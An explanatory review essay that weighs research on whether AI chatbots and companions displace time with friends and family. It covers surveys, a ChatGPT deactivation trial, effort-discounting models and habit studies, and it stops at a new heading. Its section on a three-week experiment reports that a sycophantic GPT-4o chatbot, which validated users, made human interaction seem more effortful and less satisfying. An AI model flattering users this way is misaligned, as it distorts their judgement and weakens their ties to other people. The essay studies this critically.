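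The researchers accounted for how intensively people had used chatbots a year earlier and how they had felt then, so the result doesn't simply reflect long-standing unhappiness. But they couldn't account for how much time people had spent with others at that time, because they hadn't asked. Folk and Dunn surveyed people about loneliness four times in a year, so they were better able to tell which change came first.

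Only chatbot use in the first survey was clearly measured before well-being in the second. Once the researchers accounted for current use, that earlier use was barely related to later well-being (−0.03, indistinguishable from zero). They also estimated chatbot use between the surveys by combining people's answers from both. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. This could mean that recent use matters most, or that events around the time of the second survey affected both chatbot use and well-being.

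Almost two thirds of the original participants did not return. This is less concerning because all but about 40 of them had left the recruitment website. Still, those who returned had reported lower well-being at the start and had used chatbots less intensively, so the heaviest users are under-represented. By the second survey, 108 participants had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero and got similar results when they excluded these participants.

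### Asking people to blame the AI

A more direct approach is to ask users whether AI has replaced some of their time with people. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used an AI companion in the previous three months. One of the statements they rated was "I have reduced how often I arrange to meet people offline," with frequent chatting with AI given as the reason. The average score was 3.14 out of 5, slightly closer to agreement than disagreement.

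Heavier users tended to agree more with such statements (a correlation of 0.44). This is partly because of the wording, since people who rarely chat with AI are unlikely to say that frequent chatting has reduced their social life. Xiao also asked how often people saw friends or family face to face each week, without mentioning AI. Heavier companion users saw them only slightly less often (a correlation of −0.11). Squaring the correlations shows that companion use shares about 19% of its variation with agreement with the statements, but only about 1% with face-to-face contact.

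Loneliness was also more closely correlated with the belief that AI had displaced people (0.36) than with how often users reported seeing anyone (−0.09). Lonely people may be right about what they have lost, since someone can see their flatmates every day and still miss a friend they've stopped meeting. But they may also be looking for an explanation for their loneliness and find one in a survey that keeps mentioning AI.

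The link between perceived displacement and loneliness was strongest among people who define themselves through their close relationships. That seems plausible, since they have the most to lose when those relationships fade. But Xiao surveyed participants only once and warns that their answers do not show that AI had displaced anybody.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence that AI can displace time with other people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, an experiment published in November 2026 by Robert Kraut, of the 1998 internet study, and colleagues. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned each person to stop for 14 days or for just one.

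The comparison group went without AI for one day so that both groups would experience giving something up. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Participants completed questionnaires before, during and after the two weeks, and short daily surveys about how many people they had dealt with and how long they had socialised.

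The table compares how much the two groups changed. A positive figure means the outcome rose more, or fell less, among those who stopped for 14 days.

| Outcome | Difference in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
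| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The fall in loneliness was small, enough to leave the average person in the 14-day group less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. The increase in contact with people was somewhat larger. The average difference in time spent socialising over the two weeks was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups grew significantly as the days went by, so the abstract's claim of a significant increase is only half right.

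Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. This makes it less likely that participants were just trying to please the researchers, because they would then probably have reported feeling better in general. But participants knew whether they had given up AI, and this may have led them to pay more attention to their social lives or put more effort into them.

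### How a work tool could displace people

These participants mainly used ChatGPT as a tool. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use or tied for first, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore shows little about the effects of giving up an AI companion that someone confides in every night.

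AI may displace people even when it offers no companionship. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken gets an answer in seconds. If he had called his mother instead, he would also have heard about his sister's new job. He didn't want company and may not notice that he missed any, but over a year such calls could be a large part of how he and his mother stay close.

The researchers asked participants who had stopped using AI for two weeks how their social lives had changed. In their answers, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues, and 18.8% mentioned wanting more contact in general. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% had noticed little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed results.

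It is less clear that AI had been replacing other people by taking up users' time. The fall in loneliness after people stopped using AI did not depend on how much they had used it each day, although the heaviest users should have benefited most if AI had been taking up time they would have spent with others. Loneliness did fall more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Perhaps people gradually stop asking each other for things as they get used to asking AI, however long they spend on it each day. The larger fall might also reflect other differences between early and later adopters.

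The researchers also tested whether social contact explained the fall in loneliness. People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. But the researchers randomised only who gave up AI, not who saw more of their friends, so some people may have gone out more because they were already becoming less lonely.

### How far to trust the result

The loneliness result is fragile. The researchers registered a plan to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for people's scores at the start. Their main analysis instead used every questionnaire from the two weeks and also adjusted for demographic characteristics. Both changes are reasonable and can make an estimate more precise, but departing from a registered plan can also make a chance finding more likely. The researchers report that an analysis closer to the original plan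 gave estimates similar in size and direction, but they don't say in the main text whether those estimates were statistically significant.

The plan also treated loneliness and mood as separate predictions, so the researchers did not correct the loneliness result for testing both. A standard correction for two tests would raise its p-value from 0.028 to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

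The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the effect on loneliness they found. Using all the questionnaires made the estimate more precise than the plan required, but still imprecise for such a small effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. An estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result in the expected direction would have overstated it by at least three quarters.

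About 74% of the comparison group completed the final questionnaire, compared with 86% of the group that stopped using AI for two weeks, probably because the comparison group could earn a bonus of only $5.71 and the other group could earn $80. This difference could bias the result in either direction. Giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was if people left the comparison group because their social lives were getting busier, and less beneficial if they left because they felt worse.

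On the other hand, about 19% of those in the 14-day group who completed the final questionnaire had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the effect look smaller. OpenAI helped pay for the trial but had no role in its design or analysis, and the company is unlikely to have wanted this result.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 SD. This is the most intriguing result, because initial enthusiasm for doing without AI should have worn off by then. Perhaps people who had started asking a colleague for advice kept doing so. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the comparison group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant. Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered this survey, and the estimate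 is too imprecise to show that the effect had grown since the trial.

### Why adding AI and removing it can give different answers

The trials that gave people chatbots found very little change in their social lives, while the one that took AI away found a small improvement. Both findings could be right. The chatbot trials mostly added a few minutes of daily conversation for people who hadn't asked for it, whereas the other trial removed tools that people had built into their work, cooking and shopping.

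Displacement may also take longer to develop than a trial lasts. Suppose a woman who spends ten hours a week with friends starts using a chatbot. Nothing changes for the first three weeks because she has already made plans, but after a year she spends only eight hours a week with friends, and two of them have stopped inviting her. A three-week trial that gave her the chatbot would have found no loss. A two-week trial that took it away after that year might bring her back up to only nine hours, since she would see more of the friends who still call, but the other two wouldn't know that anything had changed. The second trial would therefore find a loss of one hour, when she had lost two.

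Taking AI away could also exaggerate the effect. People giving it up for two weeks might tell their friends and make plans to fill the evenings, as people do when they give up alcohol for January. In the deactivation experiment, the gap in socialising was still growing when the two weeks ended. If novelty caused the gap, it had not yet worn off, though it might well have done so by the third month.

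The participants also differed between the two studies. Most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion chatbot, while the deactivation experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

Even so, researchers will probably have to rely more on experiments that take AI away from people, for the same reason that the internet experiment failed. Once nearly everyone uses AI, people assigned to go without it will get it anyway. The obvious next trial would recruit people who talk to a companion most evenings, ask half of them to stop for several months, and count both groups' calls and visits with other people throughout. It would need a plan for anyone who became distressed, since the companion may be some participants' main source of comfort.

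Such a trial would still study only one person in each relationship. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when a user turns to a chatbot, friends and relatives lose company too. If the man with the chicken stops ringing his mother, she hears from him less, even if she has never used AI. When people give up AI, others hear from them more. The colleagues and relatives whom participants turned to during the two weeks may have enjoyed being asked or found it a nuisance, but the trial did not survey them.

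## Does an easy companion make people less willing to put effort into others?

People who gave up AI for two weeks saw other people slightly more often, perhaps only because the easier option was gone. Aledavood worries that companions also make calling a friend feel like more work than it used to.

### How effort lowers the value of seeing a friend

Effort discounting is the drop in a reward's value to a person as the effort needed to get it rises. One common formula for it is

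$$\text{value} = R - kE^2$$

where R is the reward, E is the effort and k is how much the person dislikes effort. Because E is squared, each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. If k is 0.5, raising the effort from 1 to 2 takes 1.5 points off the value, while raising it from 3 to 4 takes off 3.5.

Suppose that an evening with a friend has a reward of 10 and an effort of 4, an evening with an AI companion has a reward of 5 and an effort of 1, and an evening alone is worth 0. The friend is then worth 10 − 16k and the companion 5 − k. What a person does depends on k:

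| Dislike of effort (k) | Choice without a companion | Choice with a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Friend | Friend |
| 0.33 to 0.625 | Friend | Companion |
| 0.625 to 5 | Alone | Companion |
| Above 5 | Alone | Alone |

The companion draws people away from the friend only if their k is between 0.33 and 0.625. A woman with a k of 0.5 values seeing the friend at 2 points and chatting with the companion at 4.5. A man with a k of 0.8 values seeing the friend at −2.8 points. Both chat with the companion every evening, but without it she would go out with her friend, while he would stay home alone.

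Suppose practice makes the friend easier company and cuts the effort from 4 to 3. The friend is then worth 10 − 9k, which beats the companion for anyone with a k below 0.625, so everyone the companion had drawn away would go back. Defenders of companions hope rehearsal can achieve this, but people who have stopped seeing the friend would have to get their practice elsewhere. But people with a k between 0.625 and 1.11 used to find the friend too much effort even when they had no companion. They would now visit him if the companion weren't there, so the companion can draw them away too.

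The formula comes mostly from experiments on physical effort, and it has described people's choices in many of them, according to *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*. *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* found that light effort barely lowered a reward's value, but heavy effort lowered it sharply.

The evidence for the exact shape is weaker. Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, asked 114 people to choose between, for example, 56 zlotys for doing nothing and 80 zlotys for squeezing a hand grip 90 times. Other questions replaced the squeezes with arithmetic. The best fit for both kinds of effort came from a formula that let E have any exponent, and the squared version wasn't the best of the simpler formulas. Apart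 from a short warm-up, the money and the effort were hypothetical.

The example doesn't depend on squaring the effort. If value fell linearly with effort, as R − kE, the same groups would appear, with boundaries at 1.67 and 2.5 instead of 0.33 and 0.625. A more serious worry is that squeezing a grip may be nothing like ringing a friend who is cross with you.

### Avoiding mental work

Calling a friend takes mental effort, which people also tend to avoid. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) describes the demand selection task, which Wouter Kool, Joseph McGuire and colleagues introduced in 2010. People judge whether a digit is odd or even, or whether it is large or small. They choose between two options, one of which makes them switch between these judgements more often. Nobody tells them this or pays them to choose either option, yet they come to favour the one with less switching.

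The finding has held up in a much larger sample. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They got 93% of the harder option's judgements right, so they weren't just avoiding mistakes they couldn't prevent. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more.

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013), Westbrook, Kester and Braver measured how much pay people would give up to avoid mental effort. Participants practised a memory task in which they watched a stream of items and responded when one matched the item a set number of places earlier. The higher that number, the harder the task. Participants then chose between a hard version for more money and an easy version for less, and the researchers adjusted the lower payment until the two offers were equally attractive.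 If someone liked $1.40 for the easy version as much as $2 for the hard one, they would give up 60 cents to avoid the extra effort. Participants then had to do the task again for the pay they had chosen. They wanted more money as the task got harder, and older adults wanted more than younger ones.

*Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* replicated this with real money and a typing task. It also found that people minded the hardest work less when they could do it later. If social effort works the same way, people should find it easier to agree to lunch with a difficult friend next week than today. But people mostly choose between a companion and a friend when deciding what to do that evening.

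Not everyone dislikes effort. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* found that people who enjoy thinking tend to prefer harder tasks. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people were largely indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one.

People are unlikely to have a single effort-discounting rate, k, that can be measured with a digit task and used to predict how they treat their friends. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* reports six studies with 663 people, in which three measures of mental effort, including demand avoidance and effort discounting, did not correlate with each other. If avoiding one kind of mental work predicts so little about avoiding another, it probably predicts even less about avoiding people.

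### Avoiding empathy

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues came closer to friendship in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), which tested whether people avoid empathy. Participants chose between two decks of cards, then saw a photograph of a person. When they chose the "feel" deck, they tried to share the person's feelings and wrote about them. When they chose the "describe" deck, they stayed detached and wrote about something visible, such as age and gender. Neither choice required them to help the person.

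Across 11 studies, 1,204 people chose between two decks of cards, one of which asked them to empathize. They chose that deck only 35.5% of the time, and less often as the task went on. They avoided empathy with happy faces as well as unhappy ones, so they weren't just trying to avoid distress. In the strictest comparison, both decks asked for three words about the person's emotions, but only one asked participants to feel those emotions themselves. Participants still chose the empathy deck only 41% of the time.

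In one study, Cameron and colleagues also asked people to choose between imaginary payments for describing someone and for empathising. On average, people found $1.61 for describing as attractive as $2 for empathising, so they would give up 39 cents to avoid empathising.

The most encouraging result is that people chose empathy more often when told they were good at it. In two studies, participants who were told, falsely, that they were better than 95% of people at empathising chose it 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 22% and 33% among those told they were only average. This suggests that a companion that made a shy person feel competent with people could make them more willing to try. But the first group was also told they were only average at describing, and the second that they excelled at it, so the feedback changed the appeal of both decks.

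People's willingness to empathise seems to depend a great deal on how hard the alternative is. Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, ran a version of the task with 296 Americans. With photographs of one person, participants chose empathising over describing 34% of the time, almost exactly as Cameron and colleagues had found. With photographs of groups, they chose it 53% of the time. Empathising with a group felt about as effortful as empathising with one person (3.46 against 3.56 on a five-point scale), but describing a group felt harder than describing one person (3.30 against 2.74). The groups also showed a wider range of expressions, which may have made them more interesting. Still, if a harder alternative makes people more willing to empathise, an easier one may well make them less willing. An AI companion is a much easier alternative to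 a friend, so it could have this effect even if the friend is no harder to be with than before.

The link between felt effort and avoiding empathy is weaker than the title of Cameron and colleagues' paper suggests. People who found empathy more effortful than describing chose it less, but the correlation was only −0.23. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* and *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* found no clear link between effort and avoidance, though both studies were small.

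A bigger problem is that these findings may not apply to friends. Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, prompted 246 American adults by phone seven times a day for a week. When people noticed an opportunity to empathise, they said they had done so 88% of the time. The other person was someone very close to them in 57% of cases and a total stranger in only 6%. People may have exaggerated, since it is uncomfortable to admit ignoring someone close who is upset. They also missed many opportunities, which could be a less obvious way of avoiding effort. Even so, 88% is far higher than 35.5%.

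The card task also hardly predicts what a particular person does in daily life. Depow and Inzlicht (2025), in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, analysed the same participants, who had also done the task. Choosing the "feel" deck more often had a correlation of 0.04 with noticing opportunities to empathise, explaining less than 0.2% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.03 with deciding to empathise, which was not statistically significant. Cameron's finding therefore applies more to a student deciding whether to talk to someone new than to one who already has a best friend.

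People choose human sympathy somewhat more often than AI sympathy when both take the same effort to get. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They could then pick a card to receive sympathy written by a person or one to receive sympathy written by ChatGPT. In three experiments, they chose the human reply 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI replies they chose more highly than the human ones. So people may start with a modest preference for human sympathy, even from a stranger, and choose a companion only when getting human sympathy takes enough extra effort to outweigh that preference.

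### Effort that people value

The formula treats effort only as a drawback, but people choose effortful activities such as climbing mountains and doing crosswords. In their 2018 review *The effort paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola argued that people avoid effort but also value it, because it makes the result seem more valuable and because they sometimes enjoy the effort itself.

A well-known example is the "IKEA effect", which Norton, Mochon and Ariely described in 2012. People who had assembled a plain storage box bid 63% more for it than people given the same box ready-made. But the effect disappeared when people failed to finish building or had to take apart what they had built. If friendship works this way, people may value a friend more after helping him move house, but not after sending him messages he never answers.

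The formula can account for this. Suppose each unit of effort adds one point to the reward, so the friend's reward rises from 10 to 14 and the companion's from 5 to 6. Anyone with a k below 0.53 would then choose the friend, whereas before k had to be below 0.33. That would keep most of the people the companion had been drawing away, but only if they expect the added reward before they choose.

Effort also seems to matter to the person who receives it. In one of Wenger and colleagues' experiments, people felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply, and the link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones. Surprisingly, they thought the AI replies had taken more effort. But the human writers were research assistants working through a list of 20 situations, and a friend who visited in person would probably have done better.

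People may also learn to like effort. In *Learned industriousness* (1992), the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that if reward repeatedly follows hard work, hard work itself comes to feel less unpleasant and even mildly rewarding. A person who dreads phoning her brother but usually ends up laughing would gradually dread it less, and her k in the formula would fall. An AI companion gives its reward without the effort, so using one would not have this effect.

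Clay and colleagues tested the theory in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), with 121 people in a laboratory and more than 1,400 online. They gave some participants larger rewards for working harder on a memory task, while others received rewards unrelated to effort. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of maths problems, knowing they could earn no more money. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose harder problems than the others.

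In a later study, *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024), Lin, Westbrook and colleagues found only mixed evidence that rewarding people for choosing hard tasks made them choose harder versions of an unrelated task. Neither study tested effort in friendships. The theory gives good reason to expect that rewarding friendships make people more willing to work at friendship, but these experiments don't show that an easy companion undoes this. Evidence that people give up sooner on problems after AI help wouldn't show it either.

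People also expect some social effort to be less pleasant than it turns out to be. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder, in *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit in solitude and some to travel as usual. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, asked only to predict how they would feel, expected talking to be the least pleasant. A later study found similar pessimism among train passengers around London.

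People choose based on the rewards they expect, so underestimating how much they would enjoy seeing a friend makes them more likely to choose the companion. Suppose the woman with a k of 0.2 expects a reward of 7 from seeing her friend, when the actual reward would be 10. She now expects 3.8 points from the friend and 4.8 from the companion, so she stays in. If she went, she would get 6.8 points and might correct her mistake. A companion could keep her from finding out, even if it didn't change her willingness to make an effort or how much she would enjoy seeing her friend.

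Practice can correct this pessimism and so lower E. Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney (2022), in *Talking to strangers*, had people repeatedly approach and talk to strangers during a week-long scavenger hunt. By the end, they expected fewer rejections and felt more confident about conversation than people who had only observed strangers, and the difference remained a week later.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

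The best evidence that AI can make friends seem like harder work comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,075 American adults. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tends to flatter people even without instructions to do so, so the researchers added a step to remove any validation from the neutral version's replies. Two of the experiments also included a version that challenged people's views.

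In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally take it to. They discussed the problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 SD, p = 0.03) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD, p = 0.002). Both differences were slightly larger when the named person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

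Feeling finished with a problem may harm friendships more than expecting friendship to be hard work. A woman who expects her sister to misunderstand her may still ring, but she has no reason to if she feels she has already talked the problem through. The researchers didn't check whether anyone went on to have the conversation.

Two smaller experiments suggest why sycophancy has these effects. In the first, 228 people rated the support they wanted with a personal problem. They valued care and understanding (0.77 SD) and validation (0.64 SD) much more from someone close than from AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher than the neutral one on care (0.54 SD) and validation (0.73 SD), but not on practical advice. So the sycophantic chatbot was better at providing the kinds of support that people mainly want from other people.

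The longest experiment ran for three weeks with 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, about subjects such as relationships, careers and personal habits. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

| Outcome | Difference in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | 0.034 |
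| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.30 |

Satisfaction fell from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, a drop few people would notice in themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged each other. Its users felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers randomised only which chatbot people used, so people whose social lives were going badly may have reported both a narrower gap and less satisfaction.

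Another possible explanation is that a chatbot that takes your side in a quarrel leaves you angrier with the other person. Earlier research found that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this explanation with another 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral one did, although twelve conversations might.

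The paper's full title says that sycophantic AI makes human interaction more effortful and less satisfying "over time", which combines two separate results. The effort result comes from predictions people made after a single conversation, while the satisfaction result is an average over three weeks. The paper doesn't show that interacting with other people felt increasingly effortful as the weeks passed.

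The comparison with neutral AI also doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot. The experiment had a no-AI group, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, and the paper doesn't compare their satisfaction with anyone else's. Talking to the neutral chatbot may have made people more satisfied with their social lives, in which case the sycophantic one may have done no harm compared with using none. The deactivation experiment makes this less likely, because its participants became slightly more satisfied with their social contact when they gave up AI, but most of them had mainly used it for work.

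The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. But the chatbots forgot each conversation after it ended. A companion that remembered a user's sister's name and last month's argument might compete with people more successfully.

The results were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which counts against the view that the effect depends on the user, but such tests easily miss modest differences. All the participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot the researchers had picked, so the results are weak evidence about people who seek one out.

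Some people would probably seek out the sycophantic version. In the fifth experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

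The formula shows why people could expect seeing friends to take more effort and still see them as often. If a chatbot raised the effort of seeing a friend from 4 to 4.2, people would choose the friend over the companion if their k was below 0.30, instead of below 0.33. Only people between those two values, who were already close to undecided, would change their plans. Three weeks may also have been too short for anyone's habits to change.

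### A study of imagined companions

Another 2026 study, by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*, has attracted more dramatic coverage, in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers began by reading online comments about companions, including one user's complaint that "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends."

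They then asked 167 university students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Some read about a warm, perceptive chatbot and others about a more robotic one. The students who read about the warm chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. Students who felt closer to the imagined chatbot also tended to have both expectations.

A second experiment, with 350 students, added augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, Petrova writes that students in this condition watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room. They expected their mood to improve more and their desire to spend time with people offline to drop more.

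Nobody in either experiment used the chatbot. The students only reported what they thought such a chatbot would do to them, so neither experiment observed any loss of social ties. Their predictions may be right, but the Chicago commuters wrongly predicted how they would feel after one train journey. The students may also have been repeating the common belief that people who get close to machines become distant from other people.

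Researchers could measure willingness directly by adapting Westbrook's method to friendship. They could randomly assign people to use an AI companion or not for several months, then offer them real money to spend an evening calling a friend instead of doing something easier. If companions make people less willing to put effort into others, the people who used one should want more money to call than those who didn't.

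## Does using a companion become a habit?

In psychology, a habit is a behaviour that is triggered by a familiar cue and depends little on the person's current goals. For example, a woman has a habit of using her companion if getting into bed is enough to make her open the app, even on a night when she meant to read. Her use is then less of a choice than it would be if she weighed the companion against a friend each evening.

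*Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing how clinicians work, points out that frequent use alone doesn't make a habit. A programmer may message ChatGPT forty times a day, each time because he has a new question. Enjoyment doesn't make a habit either, since people keep up some habits long after the pleasure has gone. Attachment is a bond with something in particular, shown by distress at losing it. Addiction involves craving, failed attempts to stop and continued use despite serious harm. Brushing one's teeth is a strong habit that involves neither attachment nor addiction.

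The remedies differ too. Leaving the phone in the kitchen overnight might end the woman's bedtime habit, but it would do little for someone who misses a companion all day. If the woman simply prefers the chats to anything else she could do at eleven at night, she needs a better alternative.

### How long a habit takes to form

Habits form when someone repeats a behaviour in the same situation until the situation prompts the behaviour. A reward helps because it gives the person a reason to repeat the behaviour and, on the traditional account, strengthens the link between the situation and the behaviour. For a companion user, the situation might be going to bed or feeling lonely, and the reward might be a few minutes of relief.

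*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010) followed 96 volunteers who each chose something to eat, drink or do once a day in a fixed context, such as after breakfast. For 12 weeks, they recorded whether they had done it and how automatic it felt. Automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and missing a single day made little difference.

In *How are habits formed*, people took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their own ceiling for habit strength, with a range from 18 to 254. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times are extrapolations. Curves could be fitted for 62 people and fitted well for only 39. *The Shape of Habits*, a preprint on a multi-centre replication, notes that the 66-day figure rests on those 39 people and that nobody had yet replicated it. However, *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* cites several later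 tracking studies that found the same levelling-off curve and the same wide variation between people.

A simple version of the curve shows what this means for companion trials. If automaticity starts at zero and someone reaches 95% of their ceiling after *T* days, then the share they have reached by day *t* is

$$\text{share of ceiling} = 1 - 0.05^{\,t/T}$$

A person who uses a companion daily would be about 72% of the way to a full habit after four weeks if *T* is 66, but only 28% if *T* is 254. If *T* is 18, the habit would already have formed. A month-long trial could therefore end before many habits have fully formed.

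*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of healthy habits with 2,601 participants. Only four studies reported how long habits took to form. The medians were 59 and 66 days, the means ranged from 91 to 154 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

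All of these behaviours were things like flossing, stretching and eating fruit, so the figures may not apply to companions. Using an app that replies within seconds could become habitual faster than flossing. But *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* found that a stable context helps habits form, and a companion is available anywhere at any hour. Someone who uses it on the bus one day and in the bath another has no consistent cue, unless the cue is a mood.

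Most of this research also depends on people reporting how automatic their own behaviour is, and people can't easily observe what they do without thinking. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, raised self-reporting as a weakness of Lally's study.

### Does the behaviour outlast its reward?

The standard laboratory test for habit relies on behaviour rather than self-report, measuring whether an animal keeps working for a reward it no longer wants. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it is full or make the food nauseating. They return it to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn during the test that pressing earns something it no longer wants. A rat with moderate training presses less, which shows that it was pressing to get the food. A rat with extensive training keeps pressing, so the lever and its surroundings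 now seem to drive the behaviour.

A small 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues appeared to show the same in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five attempts to create habits through longer training, all of which failed.

In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and checked whether students kept pressing the pedal that had protected it. Another experiment used loud noise instead of shocks, and a third used a game with rewards.

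The last two repeated Tricomi's task, in which people press keys for snacks. In one, participants made about 2,100 presses in one day or 11,400 over three days, then ate as much as they wanted of either popcorn or M&Ms. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they were full of, and the three-day group adjusted just as flexibly. The gap between the two snacks in how much pressing changed was 1.41 presses a second after one day of training and 1.39 after three. But pressing felt more automatic to the three-day group, who agreed more that they had done it "without having to consciously remember to".

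People may still have habits despite these failures. De Wit and colleagues point out that three days is short compared with Lally's 66, and that longer training might have worked. They also describe a field study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. This is close to what the habit theory predicts, though the researchers hadn't created the habit themselves.

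Later attempts have mostly failed as well. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced the snacks with money, so that responding for the devalued reward cost participants money. Among 107 students, those trained for three days were no more habitual than those trained for one. Two other teams had already failed to replicate Tricomi's result, but had suggested that many of their participants formed habits on the first day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that people who kept pressing tended to be those who still liked the snack, so they may have been pressing because they wanted it rather than out of habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) also failed to detect habits with the other standard test, in which responding prevents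 the reward.

Researchers have had more success showing habits in experiments by giving people less time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment in which participants learned which key went with which picture, then had to swap two of the keys. People who had practised 4,000 times over four days pressed the old keys more often than people who had practised about 40 times, but only when they had to answer quickly. The difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond.

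Adding time pressure doesn't fix the original test, though. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of just under 30 people each the same six days of training. For one group, the correct response then changed. People gave the old response when rushed, but the rate was 28 percentage points lower when they had the longest preparation time. For the other group, the reward lost its value, and extra time did not reduce presses for it. After the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to press less when rushed, they found a decline, but it was much smaller than in the first group.

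### Do apps "train" their users?

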